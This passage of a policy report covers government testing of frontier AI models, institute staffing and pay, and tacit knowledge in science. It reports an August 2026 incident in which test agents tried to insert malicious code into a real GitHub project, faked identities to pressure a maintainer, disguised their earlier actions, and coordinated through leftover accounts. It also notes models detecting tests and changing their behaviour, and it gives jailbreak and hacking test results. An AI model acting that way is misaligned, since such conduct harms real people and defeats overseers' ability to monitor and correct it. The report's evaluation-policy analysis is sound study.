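These results partly support both sides of the dispute over Anthropic's claims. The model did something no earlier model had managed in AISI's tests. But Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* notes the sceptics' point that GPT-5.5 matched it on a range of hacking tests and was released without causing a catastrophe. AISI's account doesn't mention Anthropic changing the model in response to the test.

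### The American test of GLM-5.2

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is dated 8 July, three weeks after the Chinese company Z.ai released the model's weights. CAISI's staff downloaded the weights and ran the model on their own servers. They first reproduced two of Z.ai's published results to check that they had set the model up properly.

One hacking test, ExploitBench, contains 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The model must turn each flaw into a working attack and earns points for how much control it gains. GLM-5.2 earned 21.4% of the available points, compared with 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Mythos Preview. On a second test, drawn from a collection of 285 capture-the-flag challenges, GLM-5.2 scored 39.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 70.5%. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, and roughly equal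 to Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

CAISI also checked Z.ai's claim that GLM-5.2 ranked between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in coding ability. On an unpublished programming test that CAISI had written, GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6.

Tests of GLM-5.2's safeguards had mixed results. The model refused most of 30 requests with an openly malicious purpose, even when testers used known tricks to get around refusals. But it never refused on ten tasks that asked it to build attacks but gave no reason. In biology, it answered more sensitive questions than the American models did, but CAISI scored only whether it complied and how detailed its answers were, so some of them may have been wrong.

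Z.ai could have used these findings to improve its next model, but it could not recall copies people had already downloaded. CAISI's report lists no changes by the company.

The British and American testers moved faster with Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, another Chinese model. UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July, a week after the model's launch and four days before the company was due to release the weights. Kimi K3 did not gain full control of the target in any of the 41 ExploitBench tasks, while the strongest models did so in an average of 20. It completed "The Last Ones" once in ten attempts. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these tasks.

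Because of the way Moonshot hosted the model, the testers could run only some of their tests, and their estimate of its overall hacking ability is based only on ExploitBench. The joint report also gives GLM-5.2 a score of 24% on that benchmark, slightly above CAISI's earlier figure. Scores for the same model can differ because they also depend on the set-up.

### Two years of results

In December 2025 the UK institute published its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on two years of tests. The institute emphasises that models are rapidly getting better at hacking, biology, chemistry and software engineering, and that their safeguards are improving. Computer Weekly reports that the institute found a way around the safeguards of every system it tested. But the time its experts needed to find a general way past a model's rules rose from minutes to several hours between model generations.

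In 2026 AISI found that the length of the hacking tasks models could complete alone was doubling every few months, and that the doubling had sped up. It also estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones at hacking by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

An institute can identify trends like these more easily than a single developer can, because a company normally has privileged access only to its own models. The trends also suggest how long a test result stays useful. If open-weight models can catch up within seven months, a government that learns of a dangerous ability in a closed model has about that long to prepare for an open-weight model with the same ability, whose safeguards anyone can remove.

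### The August 2026 incident

On 4 August 2026 the institute disclosed that AI agents had acted against real people during one of its tests. An agent is a model that uses software tools to work through a task over many steps. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says the test compared a new cyber range with an existing one, using seven models in 122 runs. The testers had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, both common practice.

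In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the task. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project on GitHub, a website where programmers share and review code. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities, and used them to press a maintainer to approve the change. When someone publicly challenged it, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. Another agent left messages offering to cooperate with other agents on the same task, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind.

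The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of harm. AISI's security staff noticed the problem on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, because data was leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. They stopped all the runs within an hour.

The institute had not told the agents to deceive anyone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the task as intended, but other agents behaved this way even when they had what they needed. The testers had not specifically ruled out deception, and they had no system monitoring the agents as they worked. They had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and, by AISI's account, "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced".

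This was a failure of judgement by one of the most experienced government testing teams in the world. The institute knew how it had set up the test but did not foresee what a newer model would do under those conditions. Companies have made similar mistakes. Anthropic found four incidents in which a misconfigured test connected Claude to the open internet although Claude had been told it was in a simulation.

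The agents' visible reasoning helped investigators but did not fully show what the agents had understood. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes a passage in which one agent judged that GitHub was "genuinely real". The agent still seems to have treated the programmers there as part of the exercise. AISI said it could not be certain when the agent knew that its actions had real-world effects.

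The institute paused its riskiest hacking tests for the rest of the summer. On 1 October it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) that it could resume most of its testing, having finished a first phase of security work with help from the National Cyber Security Centre. It had tightened control of internet access, begun monitoring tests as they run, and reassessed its test designs and environments. The pause overlapped by several days with the dispute over British access to new models.

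AISI also turned the incident into a new simulated test, so it could look for the same behaviour without putting real programmers at risk. In September it reported that, in these simulations, GPT-6 Astra tried to plant malicious code in other people's software without authorisation more often than OpenAI's earlier models had.

However, monitoring may become less reliable. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reported that, in the institute's pre-deployment tests, many of the properties that let overseers catch an agent misbehaving were weakening, some faster than expected.

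### Finding dangers and certifying safety

The main criticism of such tests is that they can show that a model has a dangerous ability but not that it lacks one. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) describes a successful test as establishing a lower bound on what the model can do. Testers can also predict how the model will do on similar tasks from the same set. It is much less clear how well a score predicts performance in other settings, such as a real company's network.

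An argument that a model is unable to do something, like the one for the 2-in-40 model, requires an upper bound on the model's capability, and a failed test cannot provide one. For example, Mythos Preview failed "Cooling Tower" in the first test, but a later version of the same model completed it.

A model's failure on a test can be good evidence that it lacks a dangerous capability. If a skilled team spends months on a model with its safeguards removed and the model still can't solve beginners' tasks, it almost certainly can't take down a well-defended bank. This reasoning gets weaker as models approach the dangerous level and the margin for error shrinks. It also assumes that the model is performing as well as it can, and according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, recent models can already detect a test and change their behaviour.

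The institutes largely accept the criticism. The UK government said from the start that its institute would not certify systems as safe, and the institute words its findings accordingly. It reported that Mythos Preview was "at least capable" of attacking weak networks. CAISI likewise calls its measurements of how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2 a lower bound. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) adds that the institute wants to contribute to technical standards, not impose requirements on developers.

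They argue that testing gives developers a chance to fix flaws before release and gives governments and companies time to strengthen their defences. That is a good reason to fund an institute, but it does not settle how much weight a regulator should give a failed test.

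## How far is AI expertise concentrated in a few companies?

A regulator deciding how much weight to give a failed test would want advice from people who have run many such tests on similar models. These people are hard to count because neither a degree nor a job title reliably identifies them. It is easier to find out where new AI specialists take their first jobs, who builds the leading models and what different employers pay.

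In 2024, 442 people with new AI doctorates from universities in the United States and Canada took jobs in industry, academia or government. Companies hired 288 of them, universities 145 and governments nine, according to survey data in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual collection of AI statistics. The share going to companies fell from 77% in 2022 to 65% in 2024. Over those two years, the number going to companies barely changed while the number staying in academia nearly doubled. Stanford HAI considers this evidence against the idea that experts are fleeing universities.

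These figures are weak evidence about frontier developers. "Industry" includes banks and carmakers as well as OpenAI, and a survey of first jobs misses professors whom developers hire later in their careers. People with new PhDs in computer science may also never have tested a model for dangerous abilities.

Experience of building leading models is much more concentrated. Stanford HAI reports that the research group Epoch AI counted 95 notable models in 2025. Companies built 87 of them on their own, universities built one, and most of the rest were collaborations between the two. OpenAI had 19, Google 12, Alibaba 11 and Anthropic seven, together about half the total. Epoch AI chooses the models by hand, for reasons such as record performance or heavy citation, so the exact numbers depend partly on its judgement, but the gap between companies and universities is too large for that to matter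 much. The doctoral graduates who stay in academia may become excellent researchers without ever working on a frontier system.

Computing power helps explain this. Stanford HAI puts the world's AI computing capacity at the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, and says it has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Nvidia made over 60% of that capacity, though this does not show who controls the chips. Stanford HAI attributes the growth mainly to the largest cloud companies and to demand for frontier models. Isambard-AI, the public supercomputer that opened in Bristol in 2025, has 5,448 chips of roughly the same class, or about one three-thousandth of the world total. Testing a model takes far less computing power than building one, but the UK institute has warned that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", as MLex reports.

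### What researchers earn

The highest offers from companies are far more than a government could pay. In 2025 Meta reportedly offered one 24-year-old researcher about $250 million over four years. That is over $60 million a year, while the entire US centre gets $10 million a year, according to ABC News. Very few people receive such offers, so advertised salaries are a better guide to typical pay.

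| Post | Advertised salary |
|---|---|
| Research associate, Alan Turing Institute (August 2026) | £45,505 to £51,465 |
| Senior research associate, Alan Turing Institute (August 2026) | £57,000 to £58,482 |
| Technical staff, UK institute | £65,000 to £145,000 |
| Director, UK institute | £100,000 to £162,500 |
| Director general for AI, UK science department | Up to £174,000 |
| Chief research officer, UK institute (June 2026) | £230,000 to £240,000 |
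| Research posts at Anthropic in the US (2025) | Roughly £225,000 to £410,000, before shares |

Pay at the Alan Turing Institute (2026), Britain's national institute for data science and AI, is a reasonable proxy for university pay. The technical pay scale at the UK's AI Security Institute, set out in its *Expression of Interest*, starts above the Turing's senior grade. So the UK government can outbid academia for a young researcher, but a developer can probably double or triple the government's offer.

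The AI Security Institute's *Chief Research Officer* advertises a job co-leading the institute with its director, for a researcher with a record of original work on frontier AI. *Director AISI* offers at least £67,500 less for the director's job. The chief research officer would also earn more than the director general, whose salary appears in Civil Service World's *DSIT offers £174k for AI and emerging tech DG*. Ministers were evidently willing to upset the usual hierarchy of civil service pay to hire one good scientist, but the salary they offered was still near the bottom of Anthropic's range.

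### Staff and budgets

When Ian Hogarth arrived in June 2023 to lead the team that became the UK institute, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) employed one AI researcher. By May 2024 the institute had more than 30, Hogarth wrote in AISI's fourth progress report. In July 2026 DSIT, which then housed the institute, reported that the institute had more than 100 technical staff (DSIT, 2026).

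The UK government's June 2025 spending plans gave the institute £240 million, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. In October 2026 ministers promised another £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. ABC News says the US centre's $10 million is about an eighth of the UK institute's annual budget. That implies a UK budget of about £60 million a year, which is consistent with £240 million spread over four years.

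If 100 technical staff all earned the top rate of £145,000, their salaries would total £14.5 million, about a quarter of £60 million. The institute also has to pay for computing, grants and other staff, but it could probably afford to pay its researchers a good deal more. The civil service's view of acceptable pay seems to limit salaries more than the budget does.

The US centre can afford far fewer staff. At $300,000 a head for salary, benefits and overheads, $10 million would pay for 33 people and leave nothing for computing. The EU AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but they included lawyers, economists and policy officials, and much of their work had nothing to do with frontier models. The office also buys outside expertise, and in 2025 the Commission invited bids for about €9 million of technical help with AI safety.

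OpenAI had about 770 employees in November 2023, the month the UK institute launched, and about 3,000 by mid-2025. It spent roughly $9 billion in 2024, over 100 times the UK institute's current annual budget.

That comparison overstates the governments' disadvantage, because reviewing a model takes fewer people than building one. Most of OpenAI's employees sell subscriptions, run infrastructure, develop products or train models. Only a small fraction test models for dangerous abilities or write the argument that a model is safe, and the UK institute may well have as many people doing this work as any single developer.

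But the institute has to cover all the developers. Its research agenda also covers hacking, chemical and biological weapons, alignment (getting AI systems to do what their makers intend), control of systems that may not be aligned, and society's resilience to AI. If 100 people were divided evenly among those five areas, each area would have 20 to deal with every new model from every company. Cavanaugh and Camilleri call the technical staff the institute's most critical asset and warn against overstretching them.

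### How the institutes recruit

British law normally requires the civil service to appoint people on merit after a fair and open competition. This was a problem for the UK institute, because leading AI researchers expect to start work about a week after applying, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). The Commission regulates civil service hiring and can exempt appointments from open competition if the needs of the service justify it.

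In 2024 the institute asked for such exemptions, arguing that it had to start work quickly and that the skills it needed did not exist elsewhere in government. In response, the Commission piloted "Class Approvals", which let the institute hire a small number of people for specified types of role if it followed an agreed process that included technical and behavioural interviews. The Commission monitored the results, then raised the number of exemptions. It also publishes a list of the more senior appointments made this way.

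Stuart (2024), the First Civil Service Commissioner, told departments that initial approval for the exemption lasts up to two years. That may be long enough to build a test, but a regulator would want some of its reviewers to stay long enough to remember the last five safety cases from the same company.

A second exemption places the institute's technical posts outside the government's usual pay framework for digital specialists. A large part of each salary is a "technical allowance". At the top level, an allowance of £70,395 nearly doubles the base salary of £74,605. The employer's pension contribution of 28.97% applies only to the base salary.

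The institute can also hire technical staff of almost any nationality and sponsor their visas, according to AI Security Institute's *Careers*. Security vetting is more restrictive, since the middle levels usually require at least two years' recent residence in Britain and the highest usually requires ten. Peter Wallich, a former adviser at the institute, says in GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* that this can prevent experts from sharing what they know in classified discussions. For example, a researcher newly arrived from California who knows how to draw out a model's full capabilities may be unable to work closely with the official who knows which details of weapons chemistry are dangerous.

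Wallich also criticises rigid promotion structures and name-blind recruitment, which hides applicants' names from the hiring panel. This protects against favouritism, but in a field this small, a name may be the quickest way to learn that an applicant invented the method the institute wants to use.

US law caps pay for most federal specialists at just under $200,000. The UK institute's top technical salary is worth about $195,000, so pay ceilings cannot explain much of the difference between the two bodies. Citizenship rules may explain more, because US agencies can generally hire only citizens for permanent civil service posts. Stanford HAI reports that 55% of people who earned AI software doctorates at American universities in 2024 were not US residents. A hiring freeze also covered most federal agencies for much of 2025.

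The EU AI Office has hired many of its technology specialists as contract agents, who are temporary staff on fixed pay grades. Basic pay in the top group starts at roughly €4,000 a month, with allowances and low taxes. Contract agents at the Commission can usually stay for no more than six years. Candidates normally need EU citizenship, which excludes most people who have built frontier models in San Francisco or London. The Office has the strongest legal powers of any body discussed here, but it may also have the most trouble hiring people who can use them.

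### Movement to and from the companies

The UK institute has recruited people with substantial experience at frontier AI companies. In *Why I joined AISI*, Geoffrey Irving describes taking his first government job after leading research teams at OpenAI and DeepMind. The institute's website mentions other senior alumni of both companies.

Several of the people who built the institute have left their posts. By November 2026 its careers page called Irving the "former" chief scientist and the Oxford professor Yarin Gal the "former" research director. Oliver Ilott, the founding director, was promoted within the science department in 2025, and a former head of AI at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, temporarily replaced him, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. That year the prime minister made Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology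 officer, his AI adviser. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reports that the institute appointed Henry de Zoete, a government technology adviser and start-up founder, as director in August 2026.

This is a lot of change for a three-year-old organisation, but Ilott and Leung moved to more senior parts of government, where their experience may do more good. The departures are also weak evidence of turnover among the 100 or so technical staff. In November 2026 the careers page listed no technical vacancies, which would be unexpected if the institute were struggling to replace large numbers of researchers, but could also reflect a pause in hiring.

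Paul Christiano, who had run an alignment team at OpenAI, became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute in 2024. Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, left in February 2025 and soon joined Anthropic. People who move from developers into government bring knowledge that no disclosure rule would have produced. Moves in the other direction create a risk of regulatory capture, because an official who hopes to work for a developer has a reason to avoid antagonizing it. Banning officials from taking such jobs may deter the best candidates from applying to government.

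### Unreleased models and AI-assisted research

Even an institute full of former OpenAI staff would lose touch with frontier AI if companies kept their best models in-house. Anthropic never put Claude Mythos Preview on general sale, so outsiders needed an invitation to use a model that Anthropic's own staff could work with every day.

Pre-deployment testing gives an institute some of the experience that a developer's staff have, but it usually lasts a few weeks and involves a nearly finished model. The developer's staff also see earlier versions, failed training runs and odd behaviour that colleagues fixed during development. They may recognise a problem in the final model because they have seen it before.

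Developers also increasingly use their models to do AI research, and the evaluation group METR concluded in November 2026 that this was probably the main reason Anthropic's progress had accelerated. If a company uses an unreleased model to build the next one, outside researchers with only public tools will fall further behind. The institute's tests also go out of date sooner, so it has to build new ones faster just to understand models as well as it does now.

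AI could also narrow the expertise gap between companies and government reviewers by reducing how much company employees know. When a model designs an experiment, runs it and interprets the result, the employees may understand the work less well than if they had done it themselves. Some of the remaining expertise would be in the model, and a regulator with access to the same model could use it too.

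### Learning from open-weight models

Outsiders can get a good deal of practice with open-weight models. The AI Security Institute found that the best of these trail closed models at hacking by only a few months. Anyone with enough computing power can experiment on open-weight models for as long as they like, which developers would seldom let outsiders do with closed models.

Someone who has spent a year eliciting capabilities from open-weight models has learned to recognise misleading scores. Most of that skill should carry over to a new closed model, so testers who work with models six months behind the frontier are not six months behind in skill.

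Outsiders learn little from open weights about how developers train their models. Of the 95 notable models of 2025, developers released 80 without their training code and only four with fully open code. The non-profit Allen Institute for AI is an exception, publishing the data and code for its Olmo models as well as the weights. These models are much smaller than the largest commercial ones, but Stanford HAI notes that one achieved results comparable to xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. A government team that built a similar model would learn things it could not learn from testing alone.

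The lag matters most when a new model does something earlier models did not. Before the incident it disclosed in August 2026, the UK institute relied too long on a judgement formed with weaker models, even though its staff had early access to the newest ones. A regulator that had only used open-weight models would always be relying on old judgements.

Open-weight models probably narrow the gap in general testing skill, but internal models and AI-assisted research widen it for the newest systems. A regulator deciding whether to trust a safety case for a new frontier model faces this wider gap.

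### Can other governments copy the UK institute?

The UK institute is the best evidence that governments can hire AI experts, although it is often argued that they pay too little to do so. It grew from one researcher to over 100 in three years, recruited people who had led teams at the top companies, and was the first to report several important facts about frontier models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say it has brought top technical talent into government despite offering less than the private sector.

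The institute pays less, but it advertises early access to models, plenty of computing power, freedom to publish, research without product pressure and direct access to the prime minister's office. A government could offer most of these without matching Anthropic's salaries, though it would need top-level political support, a large budget and a hiring regulator willing to be flexible.

A local supply of experts is not enough. The United States has far more of them than Britain, but its centre has had an eighth of the British institute's funding and no lasting leadership. London also has advantages that many capitals lack, including Google DeepMind's headquarters and strong universities nearby. Ten or more countries cannot all hire the same few hundred people, and a new institute has to compete for them with the British one as well as with the companies.

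Early access to new models is the hardest part of the offer for other governments to copy. Developers have to agree to it, and few would give a dozen governments the same access before a launch. Even the UK institute lost early access for a time in 2026. If that happened regularly, researchers who took a pay cut to work on the newest models would have less reason to stay.

The institute's success has not yet spread through the British government either. The Civil Service Commission has extended Class Approvals to other organisations, but its *Exceptions to recruitment on merit* still names AI as a field where the civil service "simply struggles to recruit". The science department praised the institute's growth in its annual report, but also listed a shortage of skills, especially digital ones, among its principal risks. Wallich and a colleague have trained over 400 civil servants in the basics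 of frontier AI, which should help them ask better questions but will not make them experienced testers.

A regulator would also offer a different job. The institute hired people to do research, much of which they could choose and publish. Reviewing safety cases means reading a company's confidential documents under a deadline, arguing about thresholds and perhaps defending the decision in court. Some researchers would take that job because a regulator can make a company change its plans and the institute cannot. Others came for the research, and the institute's record does not show how many would stay if the work became mostly review.

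## What is tacit knowledge, and can a written report convey it?

A reviewer who reads a company's confidential documents learns what its staff wrote down, but skilled people usually know more than they write down. Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-British chemist who became a philosopher, called the rest tacit knowledge. He developed the idea in *Personal Knowledge* (1958) and summed it up in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966): "we can know more than we can tell".

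One of Polanyi's examples is riding a bicycle. A cyclist who starts to fall to one side steers towards that side, and for a given tilt, the curvature of the turn has to be inversely proportional to the square of the speed. Few cyclists know this rule, and someone who memorised it would still fall off. So even a correct and complete written rule may not give the reader the skill.

Polanyi thought scientists also depend on skills like this, which they pick up by working alongside someone experienced. He argued mostly from examples, but the sociologist Harry Collins later went into laboratories to see what happened when scientists tried to reproduce each other's work.

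### Copying a laser

In early 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure, something other laboratories had failed to achieve. By the summer of 1971, seven British laboratories had built one or were trying to. For *The TEA Set* (1974), Collins interviewed scientists at all seven, and later at the five North American laboratories involved in bringing the technique to Britain. The laser suited his study because it was easy to tell whether a copy worked. It was also fairly simple, and someone who had built the basic version could build another in a few days.

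Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried, using internal reports as well as published articles. The laboratories that succeeded had visited, telephoned or exchanged staff with one that already had a working laser. Two attempts to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built the laser also failed.

In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins gives an example of what the documents left out. The laser's circuit diagram was correct, but circuit diagrams don't show how long a wire should be. People working from the diagram naturally put a heavy capacitor on the bench and ran a lead up to the top electrode. The lead was too long, and its inductance, or resistance to changes in current, stopped the laser from working. Anyone who had visited a successful laboratory would have built a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the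 electrode.

Written instructions could also make the job look harder than it was. One laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. A British laboratory found this impossible, and Collins estimates that it wasted about six months and £2,000. Another built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape, and an American one did so with pieces of aluminium banister rail.

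Some of the scientists were also secretive. Nobody refused a visit outright, but those who felt they were competing with their visitors answered questions without volunteering anything. One told Collins that he had always told the truth, "but not the whole truth". A developer could likewise answer an official's questions truthfully while withholding anything the official doesn't know to ask about.

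Collins warned that the field he had picked probably suited his argument unusually well, because the technique was new and scientists had not learned it during their training. Later articles on the laser were also more helpful. One included scale drawings and part numbers, but an American laboratory that decided to follow it first phoned its authors to check the measurements, and changed the electrode material because of the call.

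### Measuring sapphire

Collins's second case is closer to the problem of testing an AI system. For about 20 years, a group at Moscow State University had reported that sapphire has a very high "quality factor", meaning that a crystal of it rings for a long time after being struck. Western physicists wanted such a material for the mirrors in gravitational wave detectors. The Russians had measured quality factors of up to 400 million, but until the summer of 1999 nobody elsewhere had measured much above 50 million (Collins 2001, *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*).

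To measure the quality factor, physicists hang a crystal in a loop of thread inside a vacuum chamber, set it ringing and record how fast the vibration dies away. Energy can leak through the thread, its clamp or the remaining air, and any leak makes the reading too low. It is much harder to get too high a reading by accident. Tests of AI capabilities have the same bias, because poor elicitation lowers the score.

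In 1998 a team from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow, and a Russian physicist whom Collins calls Checkhov then spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high reading. Checkhov returned in the summer of 1999, and after another week of work the team measured a quality factor of over 100 million. A member of the Glasgow team later repeated the result at Stanford without any Russians present.

The Glasgow team had learned several things from watching Checkhov. He used much shorter threads than they did and pumped out less air for his trial runs, which halved the pumping time and let him do more of them. A book by the Moscow group had mentioned that the thread needed a film of fat, such as pork fat, but words could not convey how much. Checkhov sometimes ran the thread across his nose or behind his ear, and the team found that this worked only for people with the right kind of skin.

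The Glasgow team leader said that the main thing they had learned was patience. They used to accept a figure if they got it several times in a morning, while Checkhov would make tiny adjustments for days before he believed it. An AI tester who stops when the score levels off may be stopping too early, as the Glasgow team used to.

The visits also built trust. The Glasgow team became convinced that the Russian results were right before they had seen any high readings. They stayed convinced even after spending three weeks on a crystal Checkhov had left them, which he then found was not as good as he had said. Their trust was justified, and without it they might have given up. But such trust would be risky in a regulator. An official who has spent a good week with capable and likeable engineers may start giving their company the benefit of the doubt.

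Collins mentions that an Australian group briefly reported an independent replication in July 1999, using tungsten wire, so personal contact was not the only way to get the result.

He also suggests an easy improvement to scientific papers, which is to state how hard a result was to get: how many attempts the first success took, and how many it takes now. Developers could do the same for safety tests. If a model breaks into 2 of 40 practice networks, it matters a great deal whether the testers spent an afternoon on it or tried 60 different set-ups over three months.

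### Secret, unwritten or hard to write

Collins uses "tacit knowledge" broadly, for anything scientists can pass on through personal contact but have not put, or cannot put, into words or diagrams. He divides it into five kinds. The AI examples in this table are hypothetical.

| Kind | Example from the laboratories | Possible example at an AI developer | How a regulator might get it |
|---|---|---|---|
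| Concealed | A scientist answers only what visitors ask | The report leaves out test runs that went badly | A legal duty to disclose |
| Mismatched salience (each side pays attention to different details) | The length of the thread holding the crystal | A time limit on one of the model's tools, which nobody thought worth mentioning | Asking the right question, or watching a test |
| Ostensive (easier to show than describe) | The right amount of grease | What it looks like when a model gives up too early | Annotated transcripts |
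| Unrecognised | A habit that helps, though nobody has noticed it | A team's usual way of wording prompts | Watching the team, or experiments that isolate the habit |
| Uncognised (people can do it without knowing how) | Speaking one's native language correctly | A sense that a result looks wrong | Long practice alongside experts |

Only concealed knowledge is secret, and a disclosure rule could force developers to reveal much of it. Knowledge that someone has overlooked or not yet noticed is merely unwritten, and it can go into a report once somebody realises that it matters. Collins describes this as a normal part of how a science matures. Ostensive knowledge may need pictures or examples instead of sentences.

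Uncognised knowledge is the kind that people are least likely to be able to write down. But Collins says it played no major part in the sapphire case, because both groups already shared a scientific training. The delay came mostly from details that people could eventually describe or demonstrate. This fits the cautious wording of Buhl and colleagues' claim.

### Designing nuclear weapons

Developing nuclear weapons took thousands of people and produced decades of documents, whereas work on a laser or a crystal involves a few people in one room. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) nevertheless concluded that tacit knowledge was so important to the technology that if everyone stopped designing nuclear weapons for long enough, later designers would partly have to reinvent them.

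MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* includes a version of a study based on interviews with nearly fifty current and retired staff of nuclear weapons laboratories. It reports that designers had computer programs of up to a million lines for predicting explosions, but still relied on experience to know which predictions to trust. One designer had tried to put this experience into a classified textbook but failed because it was "too dynamic". Interviewees said that a new designer took about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully.

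Early attempts to copy the atomic bomb also suggest that written instructions are not enough. A spy gave the Soviet Union a detailed diagram and description of the first American plutonium bomb. Soviet scientists took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had needed to invent it. Britain had over 20 scientists who had worked on the American project, and they helped write a manual from memory, but the British bomb still took five years. Nobody on the team had been involved in every part of the American work, and they knew little, for example, about how to cast plutonium.

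This evidence is weaker than it looks, as MacKenzie and Spinardi partly acknowledge. The Soviet and British programmes also had to produce their own plutonium, so the delays don't show how long the design alone would have taken. Some interviewees may have stressed judgement because they opposed a ban on nuclear testing. Each country that followed the United States also seems to have succeeded in its first test, which suggests that a capable team can make a lot of progress with little help from people who have done it before.

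Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes a 1960s test of how far public documents alone would get someone. An American weapons laboratory recruited three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons and asked them to design one from unclassified sources. They succeeded, though they never had to build the bomb. A regulator reviewing a safety case also works mainly on paper, so this experiment may be a better comparison than the long struggle to produce a working weapon.

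### Judging work without being able to do it

A regulator needs to be able to tell whether a developer's account of a frontier model is accurate, but it doesn't need to be able to train one. In *Expertise Revisited I*, Collins and Evans (2015) distinguish contributory expertise, the ability to do the work of a field, from interactional expertise, the ability to understand and discuss that work as its practitioners do. People can acquire interactional expertise by talking at length with practitioners, without doing the work themselves. Collins and Evans say that managers of technical projects rely on it, as do scientists who review each other's papers and grant applications.

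They even suggest that someone with only interactional expertise could, in principle, do as well as a practitioner on any test that uses only language, though they call this a bold conjecture that may be wrong.

Much of the evidence comes from Collins himself, who has followed gravitational wave physicists since 1972 and spent about a decade among them from the mid-1990s. He could not do their calculations or help build their equipment. In one test, he and a gravitational wave physicist each answered seven technical questions, and nine other specialists read the answers without knowing who had written them. Seven of the nine could not tell who was who, and the other two thought Collins was the physicist.

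A second test in 2015 used eight new questions and more people. *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2016) gives the marks four specialists awarded, out of a maximum of 32.

| Who answered | Average mark from specialists |
|---|---|
| Gravitational wave physicists | 27 |
| Collins | 25 |
| Other physicists and astronomers in the same department | 19 |
| Social scientists familiar with Collins's work | 17 |

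The groups were tiny, but the other physicists did only slightly better than the social scientists, even though they had attended talks by the specialists and one had reviewed papers in the field. A government that hires good computer scientists who have never worked closely with frontier models may have the same problem.

Collins also asked two social scientists with no background in the subject to mark the answers. They gave every group between 17 and 20. A reviewer with as little background might find a careful safety case and a careless one about equally convincing.

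Collins's argument in 2000 with Barry Barish, the director of the LIGO gravitational wave project, shows what interactional expertise can do. Barish told him that a 40-metre prototype had already reduced noise to the level the full-size detectors needed, and that their four-kilometre length would provide the rest of the required sensitivity. The full-size detectors would also depend on power recycling, a technique for increasing the light inside them, and Collins asked whether the prototype had used it. It had not, and Barish accepted that the new set-up could have sources of noise that the prototype had never shown, although he considered them an ordinary engineering problem.

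LIGO detected gravitational waves in 2015, so Barish's confidence was reasonable. But Collins, who could not build a detector, had still found a difference between the conditions of the test and the conditions of use. A reviewer of the hacking test needs to be able to ask the same sort of question, such as whether the model had the tools its users will have.

This kind of expertise takes a long time to acquire and fades quickly. In 2015 Collins marked the physicists down on a question about underground detectors because he thought their answer was wrong. He later found that the accepted answer had changed over the previous ten years and he had missed the change. Frontier AI changes much faster than that, so a reviewer who loses touch with developers could be out of date within months.

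Collins and Evans also warn that a clear explanation of a science can make readers feel they understand it when they don't. Safety cases are meant to be clear explanations, so a well-written one could leave an official confident about an argument that a specialist would find serious flaws in within a few minutes.

### What staff at an AI developer may know

None of these studies examined an AI company, so their findings apply to one mostly by analogy. There is some direct evidence about elicitation and training, and it shows that developers can write down quite a lot.

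A report on elicitation can easily include the answer-format prompt that raised GLM-5.2's mathematics scores in CAISI's test. A suspicion that a score is too low is harder to convey before anyone has found out why. Staff who have used a model for months may have such a suspicion, as Checkhov did about a steady reading. They can write "we expected more than this", but the reader cannot check how good their instincts are.

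Developers have also published records of problems during training. Engineers monitor the "loss", a measure of the model's errors that should fall over time. In a 2022 paper on the language model PaLM, Google's researchers reported that the loss of the largest version had jumped suddenly on about 20 occasions. Each time, they went back to a copy of the model saved about 100 steps before the jump and skipped the next few hundred batches of data. This worked, although they did not fully understand what caused the jumps. The data was apparently not the only cause, because the same batches produced no jump when training started from a different saved copy. Meta went further that year and published the logbook of the team that trained its OPT-175B model.

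These anomalies threatened the training run, not the public. Engineers may have a similar feel for which anomalies are early signs of deception or other dangerous behaviour, but this is a guess.

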